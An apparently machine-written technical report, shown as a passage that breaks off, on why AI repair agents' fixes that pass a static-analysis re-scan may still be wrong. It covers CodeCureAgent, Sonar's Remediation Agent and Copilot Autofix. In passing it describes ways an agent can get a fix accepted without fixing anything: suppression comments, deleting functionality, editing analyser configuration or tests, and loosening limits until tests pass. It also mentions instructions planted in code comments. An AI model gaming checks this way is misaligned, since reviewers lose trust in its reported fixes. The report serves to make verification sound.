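# Whether an automated code fix that passes static analysis is correct

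## What a passing check shows and what a correct fix needs

A static analyser is a program that inspects source code without running it and issues a warning for each place where the code breaks one of its rules. Two of the best known are SonarQube, which checks general code quality, and CodeQL, which GitHub develops mainly for finding security holes. Automated repair tools, most of which now run on language models, take a warning, edit the code and run the analyser again. Many tools accept the edit if this re-scan shows that the warning has gone and no new one has appeared.

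That result does not establish that the edit is correct, and one small function is enough to prove it. Amidst, an open-source Java program that draws maps of Minecraft worlds, has to put versions of the game in order. Simplified, one of its functions reads:

```java
int compareNewerIsGreater(Version v1, Version v2) {
    return compareNewerIsLower(v2, v1);
}
```

`compareNewerIsGreater` calls `compareNewerIsLower`, which ranks newer versions lower. By Java's convention for comparisons, `compareNewerIsLower` returns a negative number when the first argument is the newer version, a positive number when the second is, and zero when they are equal. `compareNewerIsGreater` deliberately swaps the arguments to reverse this ranking. SonarQube's rule S2234 still reports the call, because the argument names match the called function's parameter names but are in a different order, which often means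 that a programmer mixed them up.

Suppose a repair tool follows the warning and puts `v1` first. The names now line up, so S2234 has nothing to report, and the code still compiles because both arguments have the same type. With two version numbers the effect looks like this:

| Call | Result before the edit | Result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| `compareNewerIsGreater(1.12, 1.8)` | `compareNewerIsLower(1.8, 1.12)` gives +1 | `compareNewerIsLower(1.12, 1.8)` gives −1 |
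| `compareNewerIsGreater(1.8, 1.12)` | `compareNewerIsLower(1.12, 1.8)` gives −1 | `compareNewerIsLower(1.8, 1.12)` gives +1 |
| `compareNewerIsGreater(1.8, 1.8)` | 0 | 0 |

After the edit, the function does exactly what `compareNewerIsLower` does. It ranks 1.12 below 1.8, so any list that relies on it comes out in reverse order.

This wrong fix is hypothetical. In the real case, described in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) by Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, a repair agent looked up the uses of both functions, concluded that the inversion was deliberate and left the call unchanged. It added a `NOSONAR` comment, which makes SonarQube skip the line. The agent was right, but the re-scan would also have accepted the wrong fix.

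### How an analyser arrives at a warning

An analyser first parses the source text into a syntax tree, whose nodes are the program's statements and expressions. Many rules match patterns in that tree. S2234 needs little more than a call, the names of its arguments and the declaration of the called function. Error Prone, a checker for Java, has a similar rule. According to its documentation, *ArgumentSelectionDefectChecker*, swapping arguments can be legitimate, as when code that rotates an image exchanges width and height.

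Other rules depend on where a value comes from and where it ends up. CodeQL builds a second structure, the data-flow graph, for these rules. Its nodes are the program elements that carry values when the program runs, and its edges show where a value can go next. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example of `x || y`, where one edge leads from `x` to the whole expression and another from `y`, because the expression may evaluate to either. Local analysis follows edges within a single function. Global analysis also follows them between functions and through the properties of objects, but it takes longer. Taint tracking adds edges for values that are derived from other values but not identical to them. For example, if `x` is untrusted, then `y` is untrusted too after `y = x + 1`.

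GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in JavaScript and TypeScript* gives a simple query (CodeQL's word for a rule) for finding command-line arguments that reach `readFile` as a file path. A program might store the argument in a variable and pass it to a helper function that opens the file. A pattern over the syntax tree would not connect these lines, but the data-flow graph joins them into one path, which the query reports as a warning. GitHub notes that such code is not necessarily a problem. Whether it is a defect depends on who runs the program and which files they are allowed to read.

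The graph also never represents the program exactly. GitHub lists several difficulties: the source of standard library functions is unavailable, some call targets are known only at run time, and two names can refer to the same memory, so a write through one changes the value of the other. More advanced techniques include symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions under which each path runs, and abstract interpretation, discussed below.

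### Passing and correct, defined

Call the original program P and the edited one P′. Let W(P) be the set of warnings that the analyser reports on P, with line numbers adjusted so that a warning that has only moved counts as the same warning, and let w be the one the tool set out to clear. The edit is a passing fix when

w ∉ W(P′) and W(P′) ⊆ W(P).

The first half says that the target warning is absent, the second that no new warning has appeared.

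For correctness, let P(x) be everything observable that P does on input x: the value it returns, the files it writes, the errors it raises. Let D be the inputs on which the defect shows, and R the inputs on which P already behaves as it should. The edit is a correct fix when

P′(x) is right for every x in D, and P′(x) = P(x) for every x in R.

Some inputs may lie outside both sets because P has other, unrelated bugs. The fix doesn't have to correct those bugs, but it must not add to them. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016) describes this kind of improvement as relative correctness, where one program can be "more-correct" than another with respect to a specification even if neither fully satisfies it.

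A spurious fix is a passing fix that is not correct. The definition of passing does not include what the program outputs, which is why the Amidst example was easy to build.

D is empty for many warnings. In the sample of 1,000 SonarQube warnings that Joos and colleagues used, 87.7% were code smells rather than bugs or security problems. A code smell is SonarQube's term for code that is hard to maintain. When a smell causes no wrong output, a correct fix removes it without changing any output. Correctness then depends almost entirely on the second condition, which the re-scan doesn't check.

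R is hard to pin down because it depends on what the program's developers intended. For security patches, *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) proposes using the old program P as a substitute reference on every input that does not make it crash. An input in this group is called a witness if the patched program behaves differently on it. A single witness proves that behaviour has changed, but not that the change is wrong, because P may mishandle an input without crashing. Two patches to OpenSC, a smart-card library, show this. In one of them, the old code released a block of memory when a return code was zero, which means success, and then used the memory again. When the return code was negative, which means failure, the program carried on as if nothing had happened. The developers changed the condition so that the program releases the memory and returns the error when the return code is negative.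 This fixed the crash and also deliberately changed what happens on inputs that had never caused one.

Research papers usually call a fix "plausible" when it has passed some set of checks, but the checks differ, so comparing "plausible" rates across papers is risky. For Joos and colleagues, a plausible fix has passed the build, the re-scan and the project's tests. For Sarker and Lahiri, it stops the crash and shows no change in behaviour on the inputs they tried. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair by Hu, Li and colleagues, uses the term for a patch that has passed validation from a security perspective but may still not fix the vulnerability.

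### Four reasons why a pass is not enough

**The rule only approximates the defect.** S2234 is meant to catch a wrong value reaching a parameter, but it checks the order of names. Take a call `resize(height, width)` to a function that expects the width first, and suppose that this time the programmer swapped the arguments by mistake. Renaming the two variables to `h` and `w` clears the warning, but the picture is still distorted. With Error Prone, just adding a comment that contains the parameter's name is enough to stop the warning. Data-flow rules have the same weakness. If an edit sends an untrusted value through a function for which the graph has no edge, the path breaks in the graph and the warning disappears, but the value still arrives when the program runs.

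**A rule checks only one property of the code.** A fix can remove the defect and still break something else. Rule S1104 objects to public fields, and the running example in Joos and colleagues is a public field called `_number` in a client library for Gerrit, a code-review system. The agent made the field private, renamed it `number`, added the usual access methods and updated the places that used it. It also added the annotation `@SerializedName("_number")`, which keeps the old name in JSON, the text format in which the server sends its data. Without the annotation, the fix would still satisfy S1104, which concerns only who may access a field, but the library that fills in the object would look for an entry called `number` and not find it.

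Running more rules narrows this gap but doesn't close it. SonarQube's default Java profile had 479 rules in that evaluation, all written to apply to any Java project, so none could specify that newer Minecraft versions should rank higher in one function and lower in another. Security analysers are narrower still. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 of them and found that together they can detect 161 kinds of weakness, but that most concentrate on a small set such as injection flaws and memory errors.

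**The warning may be a false alarm.** In that case there is no defect to remove, and an edit can at best leave behaviour unchanged. Amidst is one such case. Another is in the project Nukkit, where SonarQube reported a private field as unused and the tool's documentation advised deleting such fields. The class carried an annotation from Lombok, a library that generates code during compilation, and the generated constructor used the field. Deleting the field would have broken the code that called this constructor. SonarQube 10.6 later added special treatment for this case, so the warning disappeared without any change to the code.

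False alarms are common, so a repair tool that treats every warning as a real defect will regularly edit code that had nothing wrong with it. The agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, classed 304 of the 1,000 warnings as false alarms. One author then checked 291 warnings by hand, one for each rule that occurred. The agent had classed 100 of these as false alarms and 191 as real defects, and the author found 19 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. By that author's judgement, 86 of the 291 warnings were false alarms, or about 30%. The share will differ between projects and analysers.

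**Most rules forbid something, so deleting code can satisfy them.** A call that no longer exists cannot have its arguments in the wrong order, and a program that opens no files passes no untrusted path to `readFile`. In general, a program that does nothing meets every requirement of the form "this must never happen". Sarker and Lahiri describe a patch that comes close to this, again from OpenSC. A function converted a name to a number and used it as an array index without checking that it was in bounds. The developers added the missing check, but a different patch reversed a condition, so that the function rejected every name it had successfully read. This prevented the out-of-bounds write, but it also stopped the function from creating files, which was its job. The patch was checked by replaying the crashing input, not by re-scanning the code, and it passed that check, the build and the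 project's own tests. An analyser looking for out-of-bounds writes would also have found nothing to report.

This differs from the Gerrit example, where the damage would be an accidental side effect of attempting a sensible repair. Removal is often the simplest way to pass the check, so a tool that searches for any edit the analyser accepts will tend to find it.

### What Rice's theorem adds

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is a property of what programs compute if any two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it.

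The proof rests on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose some program T has the property in question and a program that never halts lacks it. (If programs that never halt have it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i, discards the result and then does whatever T does. If M halts on i, the new program computes what T computes and so has the property; otherwise it never halts and so lacks the property. An algorithm that could always decide the property could therefore always decide whether M halts on i, which Turing showed to be impossible.

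Agreeing with P wherever P was right is a property of this kind. So no algorithm, including an analyser or a language model, can return the correct verdict on every possible fix. Each must miss a defect, raise a false alarm or give no answer on some programs.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular fix is right. Amidst recognises a finite list of versions, so a few loops could compare the old function with the new one on every pair of versions. The theorem does not explain the error in the Amidst edit, because the order of two names is a fact about the program's text, which SonarQube can establish without error. It also gives no estimate of how often passing fixes are wrong.

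More importantly for anyone setting up a check, the theorem is about deciding properties that somebody has already stated. Even if an analyser could answer every question about a program's behaviour without error, someone would still have to ask it whether newer versions rank higher in `compareNewerIsGreater`, and no SonarQube rule checks that. Much of the gap between passing and correct is a missing specification, which more computing power or a better algorithm does not supply.

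### What a sound analysis guarantees

Some analysers are sound, meaning that within their stated assumptions they never miss a violation of the property they check. A pass from a sound analyser therefore proves, under those assumptions, that the code has that property, which is more than showing that a pattern was not found. This is the best argument for trusting a re-scan, but it holds only for the property checked.

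Abstract interpretation is the standard way to get there. The analyser does not run the program on one input after another. It computes, for each point in the program, a description loose enough to cover every state that could occur there. Logozzo and Martel (2013), in *Automatic Repair of Overflowing Expressions with Abstract Interpretation*, write the requirement as

⟦P⟧(pc) ⊆ γ(⟦P⟧ᵃ(pc)).

The analyser's description allows every state that P can really reach at point pc, so if no allowed state violates the property, no reachable state does. The description may also allow states that P cannot reach, which can cause false alarms but never a missed defect. Rice's theorem rules out an analysis that is exact for every program, so a sound analysis gives up precision to keep this guarantee.

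Their main example is the statement `x = -y`, where y is a negative 32-bit integer. The description of y is the interval from −2³¹ to −1. Negation gives 1 to 2³¹, and the upper end is one more than a 32-bit integer can hold, so the analyser warns of an overflow. One possible fix is

`y == MinValue ? 0 : -y`

which returns 0 in the single troublesome case. A sound analyser will pass this and will be right to do so, since no input can make it overflow. When y is −2,147,483,648, however, the answer should be 2,147,483,648 and the expression gives 0.

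Logozzo and Martel therefore do not accept it as a *verified repair*, which must provably not overflow and must equal the original expression when both are evaluated with unlimited integers. Converting y to a 64-bit integer before negating it meets both conditions. So does reordering a sum to keep every partial total within the permitted range, because the final total stays the same. The second condition can be applied here because ordinary arithmetic defines what a formula should mean, but most code has no such reference.

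Tools that repair security holes use a related technique. Hu and colleagues divide static validation of patches into re-inspection, which is the re-scan, and constraint validation. In constraint validation, the tool writes the violated safety condition as a formula, for instance that an index must stay below the length of an array. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can hold together, to check that the patched program satisfies the formula. This is much stronger than matching a pattern, but Hu and colleagues note that the rules cover few kinds of defect, and that the number of paths through a program grows so fast that tools explore them only to a certain depth. The proof does not cover anything beyond that depth.

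A proof that the condition holds also does not show what the program does when an input fails the condition. For CVE-2017-6838, a vulnerability in the sound library audiofile, the repair tool VulnFix produced a patch with a condition equivalent to the one in the human developers' patch. The developers' patch limits the size of a buffer so that the program runs correctly, while VulnFix's patch ends the program with an error code.

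*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, the most careful recent attempt to combine a language model with a sound analyser. EVIDENT filters warnings rather than validating fixes, but it aims for the guarantee that a re-scan would need. Its analyser, Eva, which is part of the Frama-C platform for C programs, is precise enough to dismiss many false alarms but too slow to run on a whole Linux kernel. The model therefore writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the surroundings of one suspicious driver function and calls it, which Eva then analyses. EVIDENT drops a warning only if Eva proves that the reported error cannot occur in the harness.

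The weak point is that the model writes the program on which the proof is done. One Android sound driver rejected any value above 16, then used the value as the limit of a loop that filled an array of 16 entries. The value was a 64-bit number that an attacker could set, so −(2³² − 17) would pass the check and then become 17, one more than the array holds, when the program stored it as a 32-bit integer. If the harness had assumed values from 0 to 16, as a reasonable reader might, Eva would have produced a valid proof about the wrong program. EVIDENT therefore requires the harness to let such inputs take any value their type allows, and it checks that the harness doesn't narrow them afterwards. Two further checks confirm that the analysis reaches the suspicious line and does not skip earlier steps on the reported path.

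Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter that relies on a language model to classify each warning, with the coding agent Codex, and with several weakened versions of EVIDENT. All results below use GPT-5.5.

| Set-up | False alarms filtered out (of 160) | Real bugs filtered out (of 40) |
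|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT, with Eva deciding | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT without the harness checks | 99 | 1 |
| The same, with the model also choosing input values | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT's harnesses and Eva's results, with the model deciding | 98 | 4 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex with instructions to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |

The fourth row is perhaps the most telling. The model was given Eva's results, overruled some of them, and lost four real bugs without removing any more false alarms overall. In three of the four cases, its reasoning about how C handles integers was wrong. Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes, but their judgments still would not be proofs.

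Li and colleagues acknowledge a gap in EVIDENT's guarantee. Eva's result holds for the harness, and the three checks catch common errors in building it but don't prove that it preserves every way of triggering the bug. No misses among 40 bugs is a good record, but a true miss rate of about 7% would still produce it one time in twenty. In addition, 39 of the 40 bugs came from a single detector.

Even with a perfect harness, the proof covers only one error at one line. If a repair tool had patched the sound driver by making the function refuse every request, Eva would correctly prove that the function never writes outside the array, because it would never write to the array at all, but the phone's audio settings would no longer work.

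## Running the analyser again after a fix

A re-scan can show, at best, that an edit removed the target warning and added no others. A warning also disappears if the analyser changed between scans, ran fewer rules or couldn't read the edited file, if the flagged line moved, or if a comment suppressed the warning. Most of the steps below rule out one of these causes.

### Before the edit

Checking a fix should begin with deciding whether the warning is a false alarm. This is hard to tell after the fix, because the re-scan comes back clean whether the tool repaired a defect or needlessly changed sound code. Joos and colleagues make CodeCureAgent, the repair agent from the Amidst example, consider three questions before it edits anything: whether the rule really applies to this code, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking existing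 functionality. The second question applies to the swapped arguments in Amidst. If the warning is a false alarm, the code should stay as it is, and the only remaining decision is how to silence the warning.

The scans before and after the fix need the same analyser version, rules and exclusions (files and folders that the analyser skips). New versions routinely change which warnings appear. SonarQube 10.6, for example, stopped raising the unused-field warning in Nukkit. The *Release notes* from Sonar, which makes SonarQube, list fewer false alarms for several PHP rules in version 2026.1. Version 2026.2 dropped two Ruby rules and added 23 for Apex, the language of the Salesforce platform. An upgrade between the scans could clear a warning or add dozens without any change to the code. If an upgrade is unavoidable, scanning the original code again with the new version gives a report that can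 be compared with the scan of the fixed code.

A difference in rules between the two runs is easier to overlook. GitHub's agentic autofix, a repair tool for security warnings, checks its fixes by running CodeQL with the standard query suite, code-scanning. Projects can also use a larger suite, security-extended, or write their own queries. If the warning came from a query outside the standard suite, the second report will omit it even if the edit fixed nothing, because CodeQL didn't rerun that query. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the tool can't confirm a fix for such a warning.

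A repair tool that can edit every file in a project can also edit the analyser's configuration, where one added line can exclude a whole file from analysis. The second scan should therefore use the configuration from the original version of the project.

### Reading the second report

An analyser reports no warnings for code it has not analysed, so a file with a syntax error can look clean. This is a good reason to build the project before re-scanning it. In a project called MsgViewer, the repair agent CodeCureAgent added an extra closing bracket while trying to replace a date formatter that is unsafe to share between threads. The build failed, so the edit never reached the re-scan.

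A successful build doesn't guarantee that the analyser could parse the edited file, because the analyser has its own parser. Sonar announced error-free parsing of Java 25 only with SonarQube 2026.2, so an older version may fail to parse code that the compiler accepts. The log should show that the analyser processed the file. If unrelated warnings in the file have disappeared along with the targeted one, that is a sign that the analyser didn't process it.

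The next step is to match the old warnings with the new ones, since almost every edit shifts some lines. In simplified form, the fix for the public field `_number` in the Gerrit library inserts an import at line 16, deletes the field at line 82 and inserts four lines at line 104. Other lines of the file move as follows:

| Line before the fix | Line after the fix |
|---|---|
| 50 | 51 |
| 81 | 82 |
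| 110 | 114 |

Suppose line 81 holds a second public field with its own S1104 warning. The import added by the fix moves that field to line 82, where the target used to be, so a check that goes by line number would wrongly conclude that the fix had failed. Accepting a failed fix is a worse mistake. If there were no second field, an edit that only added the import would push the target to line 83, and a check that only looked for a warning on line 82 would accept the edit.

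CodeCureAgent avoids both mistakes by recording every insertion and deletion and using that record to translate line numbers between the original and fixed files. It finds the new position of the target warning's line and checks whether the warning is still there. It also traces each warning in the second report back to a line in the original file, and treats the warning as new if the first report has no matching warning there.

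This method can report too many new warnings. If an edit moves a line, the mapping records a deletion and an insertion, so an old warning on that line counts as new. Joos and colleagues accept this because the method never misses a warning that really is new. It also prevents a tool from clearing a warning by moving the offending line, since the warning is reported as new in the new location. However, the check can also reject legitimate reorganisation. A fix that splits a long function into several shorter ones may move a dozen old warnings, and the check will reject it for all of them. Before discarding such a fix, it is worth searching the original file for the "new" lines.

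The search for new warnings should use the full rule set, not just the rule that produced the target warning. In the Gerrit library, making the field private and adding methods called `get_number` and `set_number` would satisfy S1104 but create two violations of S100, the rule on method names. The scan should also cover the whole project, because an edit in one file can cause a warning in another.

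Joos and colleagues measured how much re-running the analyser catches by switching off parts of their check. In a test on 1,000 warnings with only the build step left, CodeCureAgent accepted 123 edits that the full check would have rejected. With the re-scan restored, it accepted 9 such edits. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. These figures show how often it failed to clear a warning or added another, but they give little evidence of how often it changed what the program does.

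### Suppressions

A `NOSONAR` comment counts as a passing fix. This is right for a false alarm, but it leaves a real defect in place and hides it from later scans. A check that only reports "passed" doesn't distinguish the two cases. Of the 968 results that CodeCureAgent's full check accepted, 303 were for warnings that the agent had classed as false alarms and silenced. A re-scan should therefore list every added suppression separately, with the rule it is meant to silence and the reason, so that a person can review it.

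Both ways of silencing SonarQube in Java code can hide more than the intended warning. `NOSONAR` silences every rule on its line, while `@SuppressWarnings` can name a single rule but applies to a whole method or class. Joos and colleagues tell their agent to prefer `NOSONAR`, because an annotation on a class may hide other warnings of the same rule, including warnings about code added later. `NOSONAR` also hides defects introduced later, but only those on its line.

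A user in the Sonar community forum thread *Rule-specific NOSONAR* asks for a comment that silences one rule on one line. SonarQube 2026.2 introduced a similar comment, `sonar-resolve`, for C, C++ and Objective-C. It names the rule, must include an explanation, and keeps the warning visible in SonarQube's interface, marked as either accepted or a false alarm. Sonar's *Tracking in-line suppression comments* recommends it over `NOSONAR` in those languages.

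Another option is to leave the code alone and mark the warning as a false alarm on the SonarQube server. According to Sonar's *Editing issues*, only people with a particular permission can do this, and a repair tool doesn't need to have it. A reply in the forum thread gives another advantage, which is that the server can raise the warning again when the code changes, whereas a comment in the code keeps silencing it. In an automated pipeline, it is sensible for the tool to propose the suppression, with its reason, and for a person to record it.

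SonarQube also has rules that report suppressions. Sonar lists S1291 for `NOSONAR` comments in JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, and S1309 for `@SuppressWarnings` in Java and `noqa` comments in Python. Searching the edited lines for these markers works just as well and doesn't depend on which rules are active. Deleting a new `NOSONAR` in a scratch copy and scanning again shows what it hides, and only the target warning should come back.

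### How CodeCureAgent puts the steps together

CodeCureAgent handles one warning at a time. It consists of a checking program, called the change approver, and two agents that run on a language model. The first agent starts with the warning's rule, message and position. In each cycle, the model chooses one tool, for example to read the rule's documentation, read part of a file or find every use of a method, and the result goes into its next prompt. The agent has at most 20 cycles to work through the three questions and decide whether the warning is a false alarm.

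The second agent has up to 40 cycles to act on that decision. For a false alarm, it can do little more than read the code and write the suppression. For a real defect, it can search the project, draft a plan and submit an edit, which may cover several files. The change approver then builds the project, runs SonarQube again and runs the project's tests. If any step fails, the agent receives the compiler errors, new warnings or failed tests and tries again. It stops at the first edit that passes all three steps.

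A fix to OpenTripPlanner, a journey-planning program, is an example of this loop. Rule S5042 had flagged code that unpacked archives without limits. Such code is vulnerable to zip bombs, which are small files that expand until they use up the machine's resources. The agent added limits on file size and compression ratio. Several drafts contained syntax errors and failed to build. The next draft repeated a piece of text several times, which raised a new warning, so the agent replaced the text with a constant. Two tests then failed because they exceeded the permitted compression ratio. The agent raised the limit, and the change approver accepted the fix.

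The re-scan worked here, but a further test or a reviewer still needs to check the last step. The tests failed because the old limit was too strict for them, and the new limit may not be strict enough to stop a zip bomb. The agent may also change a test it judges to be wrong, so edited tests belong on the same list as suppressions.

The whole process took 4.4 minutes per warning on average and cost about 3 US cents in model fees. Building, scanning and testing took up 41% of the time.

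### The SonarQube Remediation Agent

Sonar's repair tool uses SonarQube as its oracle, the software testing term for the means of deciding whether a result is correct. Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoCodeRover* how they built the tool from a research agent of the same name. In the version they describe, the agent starts when a pull request (a set of changes that a developer has submitted for review) fails the project's quality gate, a list of limits on things such as the number of serious warnings in new code.

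One failed gate can involve hundreds of warnings, so the agent divides them into groups. A warning that follows data through several places in the code gets a group to itself, while simpler warnings in the same function, class or file go together. For each group, the agent collects the relevant code, writes a patch and runs SonarQube on the result. A patch is "plausible" if it

- does not break the syntax of the file,
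- introduces no regressions, and
- resolves at least one warning in the group.

The syntax condition guards against files that look clean only because the analyser can't read them. Because SonarQube detects the regressions, "regression" here means a new warning, not a change in what the program does. The definition is also looser than the one Joos and colleagues use. It requires neither a build nor tests, and a patch that clears only one warning out of ten can meet it.

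The remaining nine go to what Mirchev and colleagues call the staged repair loop. The agent merges all the plausible patches, rewriting any that conflict, then scans the merged code because patches that are clean on their own may cause problems when combined. If the scan finds old or new warnings, the agent regroups them and starts another round, up to a fixed limit.

The import guard addresses a risk that a re-scan doesn't. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker who registers such a name can get malicious code into every project that installs the package. The guard therefore rejects any patch that uses a library outside the language's standard ones or an import it doesn't recognise. It also rejects some good patches, because replacing an outdated function or meeting certain security rules can require a new library.

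The other safeguard hides comments from the model, since an attacker could plant instructions in them. The agent replaces each comment with a unique code and restores the original before the re-scan. It therefore can't handle rules about the comments themselves, such as S1135 on unfinished "TODO" notes, and skips those warnings. Less obviously, the safeguard can also hide useful information. If a developer had written "arguments swapped on purpose" above the call in Amidst, the model would not receive the one line that explains what the code is for.

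### When clearing one warning raises another

Mirchev and colleagues found that a new warning doesn't always mean that the patch is bad. Their example concerns S106, which objects to printing log messages straight to standard output, the text stream that usually appears in the terminal. Simplified, the code goes through three versions:

```java
// Original: S106
System.out.println("Totals: " + computeTotals());

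// After the first edit: S2629
LOG.debug("Totals: {}", computeTotals());

// After the second edit: no warning
if (LOG.isDebugEnabled()) {
    LOG.debug("Totals: {}", computeTotals());
}
```

The first edit follows rule S106 by sending the message to a logger. Java still evaluates `computeTotals()` before calling the logger, even if the logger then discards the debug message. Rule S2629 flags this unnecessary computation. The second edit adds a condition so that the program calls `computeTotals()` only when debug logging is enabled.

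Mirchev and colleagues call the S2629 warning a follow-on issue. It comes from logging that the fix had to introduce, and the remedy is another edit. A regression comes from damage to existing functionality, so the remedy may be to discard the patch. The first edit doesn't meet the definition of a passing fix in either case, because it adds a warning. The distinction helps a repair tool choose the next step, though the staged repair loop sends both kinds of warning to another round.

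Telling old warnings from new ones requires reliable tracking, which Mirchev and colleagues describe as difficult. SonarQube sometimes treats an old warning as new. This does little harm when a developer is reading a list of problems, but a repair agent may mistake the old warning for a regression.

The example also shows how far a clean report can drift from unchanged behaviour:

| Version | Warning | When `computeTotals()` runs | When the text reaches standard output |
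|---|---|---|---|
| Original | S106 | Always | Always |
| First edit | S2629 | Always | Only if the logging settings send it there |
| Second edit | None | Only if debug logging is on | Only if the logging settings send it there |

The version that satisfies SonarQube behaves least like the original. The two rules are designed to change the behaviour this way, and the change is harmless if `computeTotals()` only calculates something. If the method also saves the totals to a file, the file will stop updating when debug logging is off. A script that reads the program's output may also find nothing. SonarQube accepts the final version in all these cases.

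### Who accepts the fix

In the system that Mirchev and colleagues describe, only the author of the pull request can commit the agent's changes. Each change comes with an explanation to help the author decide. They cite client feedback as evidence that the agent is useful. One client reported about 1,250 fewer hours of technical debt, which is the estimated time needed to clear outstanding warnings. That reduction reflects warnings that went away, whether or not the fixes were correct.

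Mirchev and colleagues date the agent's open beta to April 2026, while Sarkar (2026) announced it in March in *Beyond finding issues*. Sonar (2026) has sold the agent as a generally available product since June 30. It can also work through old warnings on a daily or weekly schedule, without anyone assigning them.

According to Sonar's *Remediation Agent*, the agent never merges its own work. It opens a pull request, which the customer's developers review and merge under the project's usual rules. On the same page, Sonar says the agent makes sure its fixes are correct by running the analysis again and showing only fixes that resolve the original warning without introducing new ones. This report calls these passing fixes.

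The project's own build and tests run once the pull request is open. If they fail, the agent reads the logs and tries up to three times to fix the problem, then leaves the pull request to a developer. According to Sonar's *Get pull request fix suggestions*, the agent does this only for projects that build on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

Some defects can't be fixed by editing the code. In a walkthrough, Sonar ran the agent on a copy of the AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line program for its cloud services. Rule S6437 had flagged a compromised password in a test file, with guidance to revoke and change it. The agent replaced the password with `test-password`, and the new analysis passed. If the old password ever opened a real account, it still does, and anyone can read it in the project's version history. It may equally have been a dummy value. Only someone who knows where the password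 came from can tell whether it still needs to be revoked.

### What GitHub's Copilot Autofix verifies

GitHub's two repair tools for security warnings check different things. The original Copilot Autofix writes a single suggestion, which the developer reviews and applies. The model receives the CodeQL warning, short excerpts of the code it refers to, the first ten or so lines of each file involved and the query's help text. GitHub withholds suggestions that fail "internal testing" but doesn't say what the testing covers.

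The checks that GitHub does describe apply to the product as a whole. It keeps a collection of more than 2,300 warnings from public projects, all in code that the projects' tests exercise. It applies the suggested fixes unedited, then runs code scanning and the tests to see whether

- the warning has gone,
- new warnings have appeared,
- the fix has introduced syntax errors, and
- any test result has changed.

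GitHub also inspects some of the successful fixes by hand. It reports that many suggestions could be merged unchanged, but gives no percentage. A developer looking at a particular suggestion can't assume it has been through these four checks.

Agentic autofix, which entered public preview in July 2026, explores the project, writes a fix, re-scans the code with CodeQL, revises the fix if necessary and opens a draft pull request. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes the re-scan as a re-run of "the original analysis". The tool also accepts warnings from other companies' analysers, but according to the documentation mentioned earlier, the re-run uses CodeQL and its standard suite. CodeQL can't confirm that another analyser's warning has gone, so a project that relies on such an analyser should run it on the pull request before merging. In September,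 GitHub extended the agent to code-quality warnings. According to GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026), a developer can hand over up to 25 of these at once, so a reviewer may have to judge 25 edits in one sitting.

GitHub warns that a Copilot Autofix suggestion may contain syntax errors, be inserted in the wrong place, fix only part of the vulnerability, or introduce another. It may also be valid code that changes what the program does, because the system has "no understanding of the programmer's intent". GitHub advises developers to have automated tests in place before they turn the tool on, and to review every suggestion. It also warns that a fix may add a package that the model made up. Sonar's import guard would discard such a patch, whereas GitHub tells the developer to check the package before merging.

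## How many passing fixes are wrong

Published figures for the share of passing fixes that are wrong range from 3% to 55%, and one team saw no wrong fixes. The teams used different models, required fixes to pass different checks and defined "wrong" differently, so no single figure applies to other tools. The older figures also come from models much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Fixes judged by developers

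The 55% comes from CORE, a repair tool from Microsoft Research. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Python files with CodeQL warnings. CORE gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo the flagged file, the warning and CodeQL's published advice on fixing it. If the file is too long for the prompt, the model gets only the class or function around the warning. The model writes ten revisions, nine of them with more randomness so that they differ. CORE then drops duplicates and any revision that has a syntax error or still triggers the warning. It reruns only the check behind the original warning, so a revision that causes a different warning can get through.

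The test covered 52 CodeQL checks with ten files each. CORE produced 2,397 revisions that passed CodeQL, across 453 of the 520 files. Normally a second model ranks the revisions before a developer sees them, but in this test fifteen Python developers, none of whom wrote the paper, judged all of them. They rejected 1,321 revisions, or 55.1%, but 320 of the 453 files had at least one revision that a developer accepted.

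A rejection didn't always mean that the revision broke something. The developers had instructions to reject unrelated edits, such as an added print statement, a renamed variable or a faster way of doing the same calculation. They also had to reject anything they were unsure about. For example, one CodeQL check flags `from module import *`, which imports everything a module offers. The usual fix is to list the names the file needs, but in a long file it is hard to tell whether the list is complete, so the developers could easily have rejected a correct revision. Wadhwa and colleagues don't break the rejections down by reason, so the 55.1% is the share these developers would not have merged, and the share that would have broken a program is unknown.

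Only one developer labelled each revision, so we don't know how often two developers would have disagreed. One of the paper's authors later reviewed all the labels, which should have caught careless errors but was not an independent second labelling.

Dropping duplicates may also have raised the rejection rate. If eight of the ten revisions for a file are the same correct edit and the other two are wrong in different ways, three distinct revisions remain and two of them are wrong. The rejection rate is then 67%, although only 20% of the model's revisions were wrong. Dropping duplicates can't explain all the rejections, because the developers rejected every passing revision for 133 of the 453 files. Whichever of those revisions CORE had chosen, the developer would have received one they didn't want.

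### Fixes judged by tests

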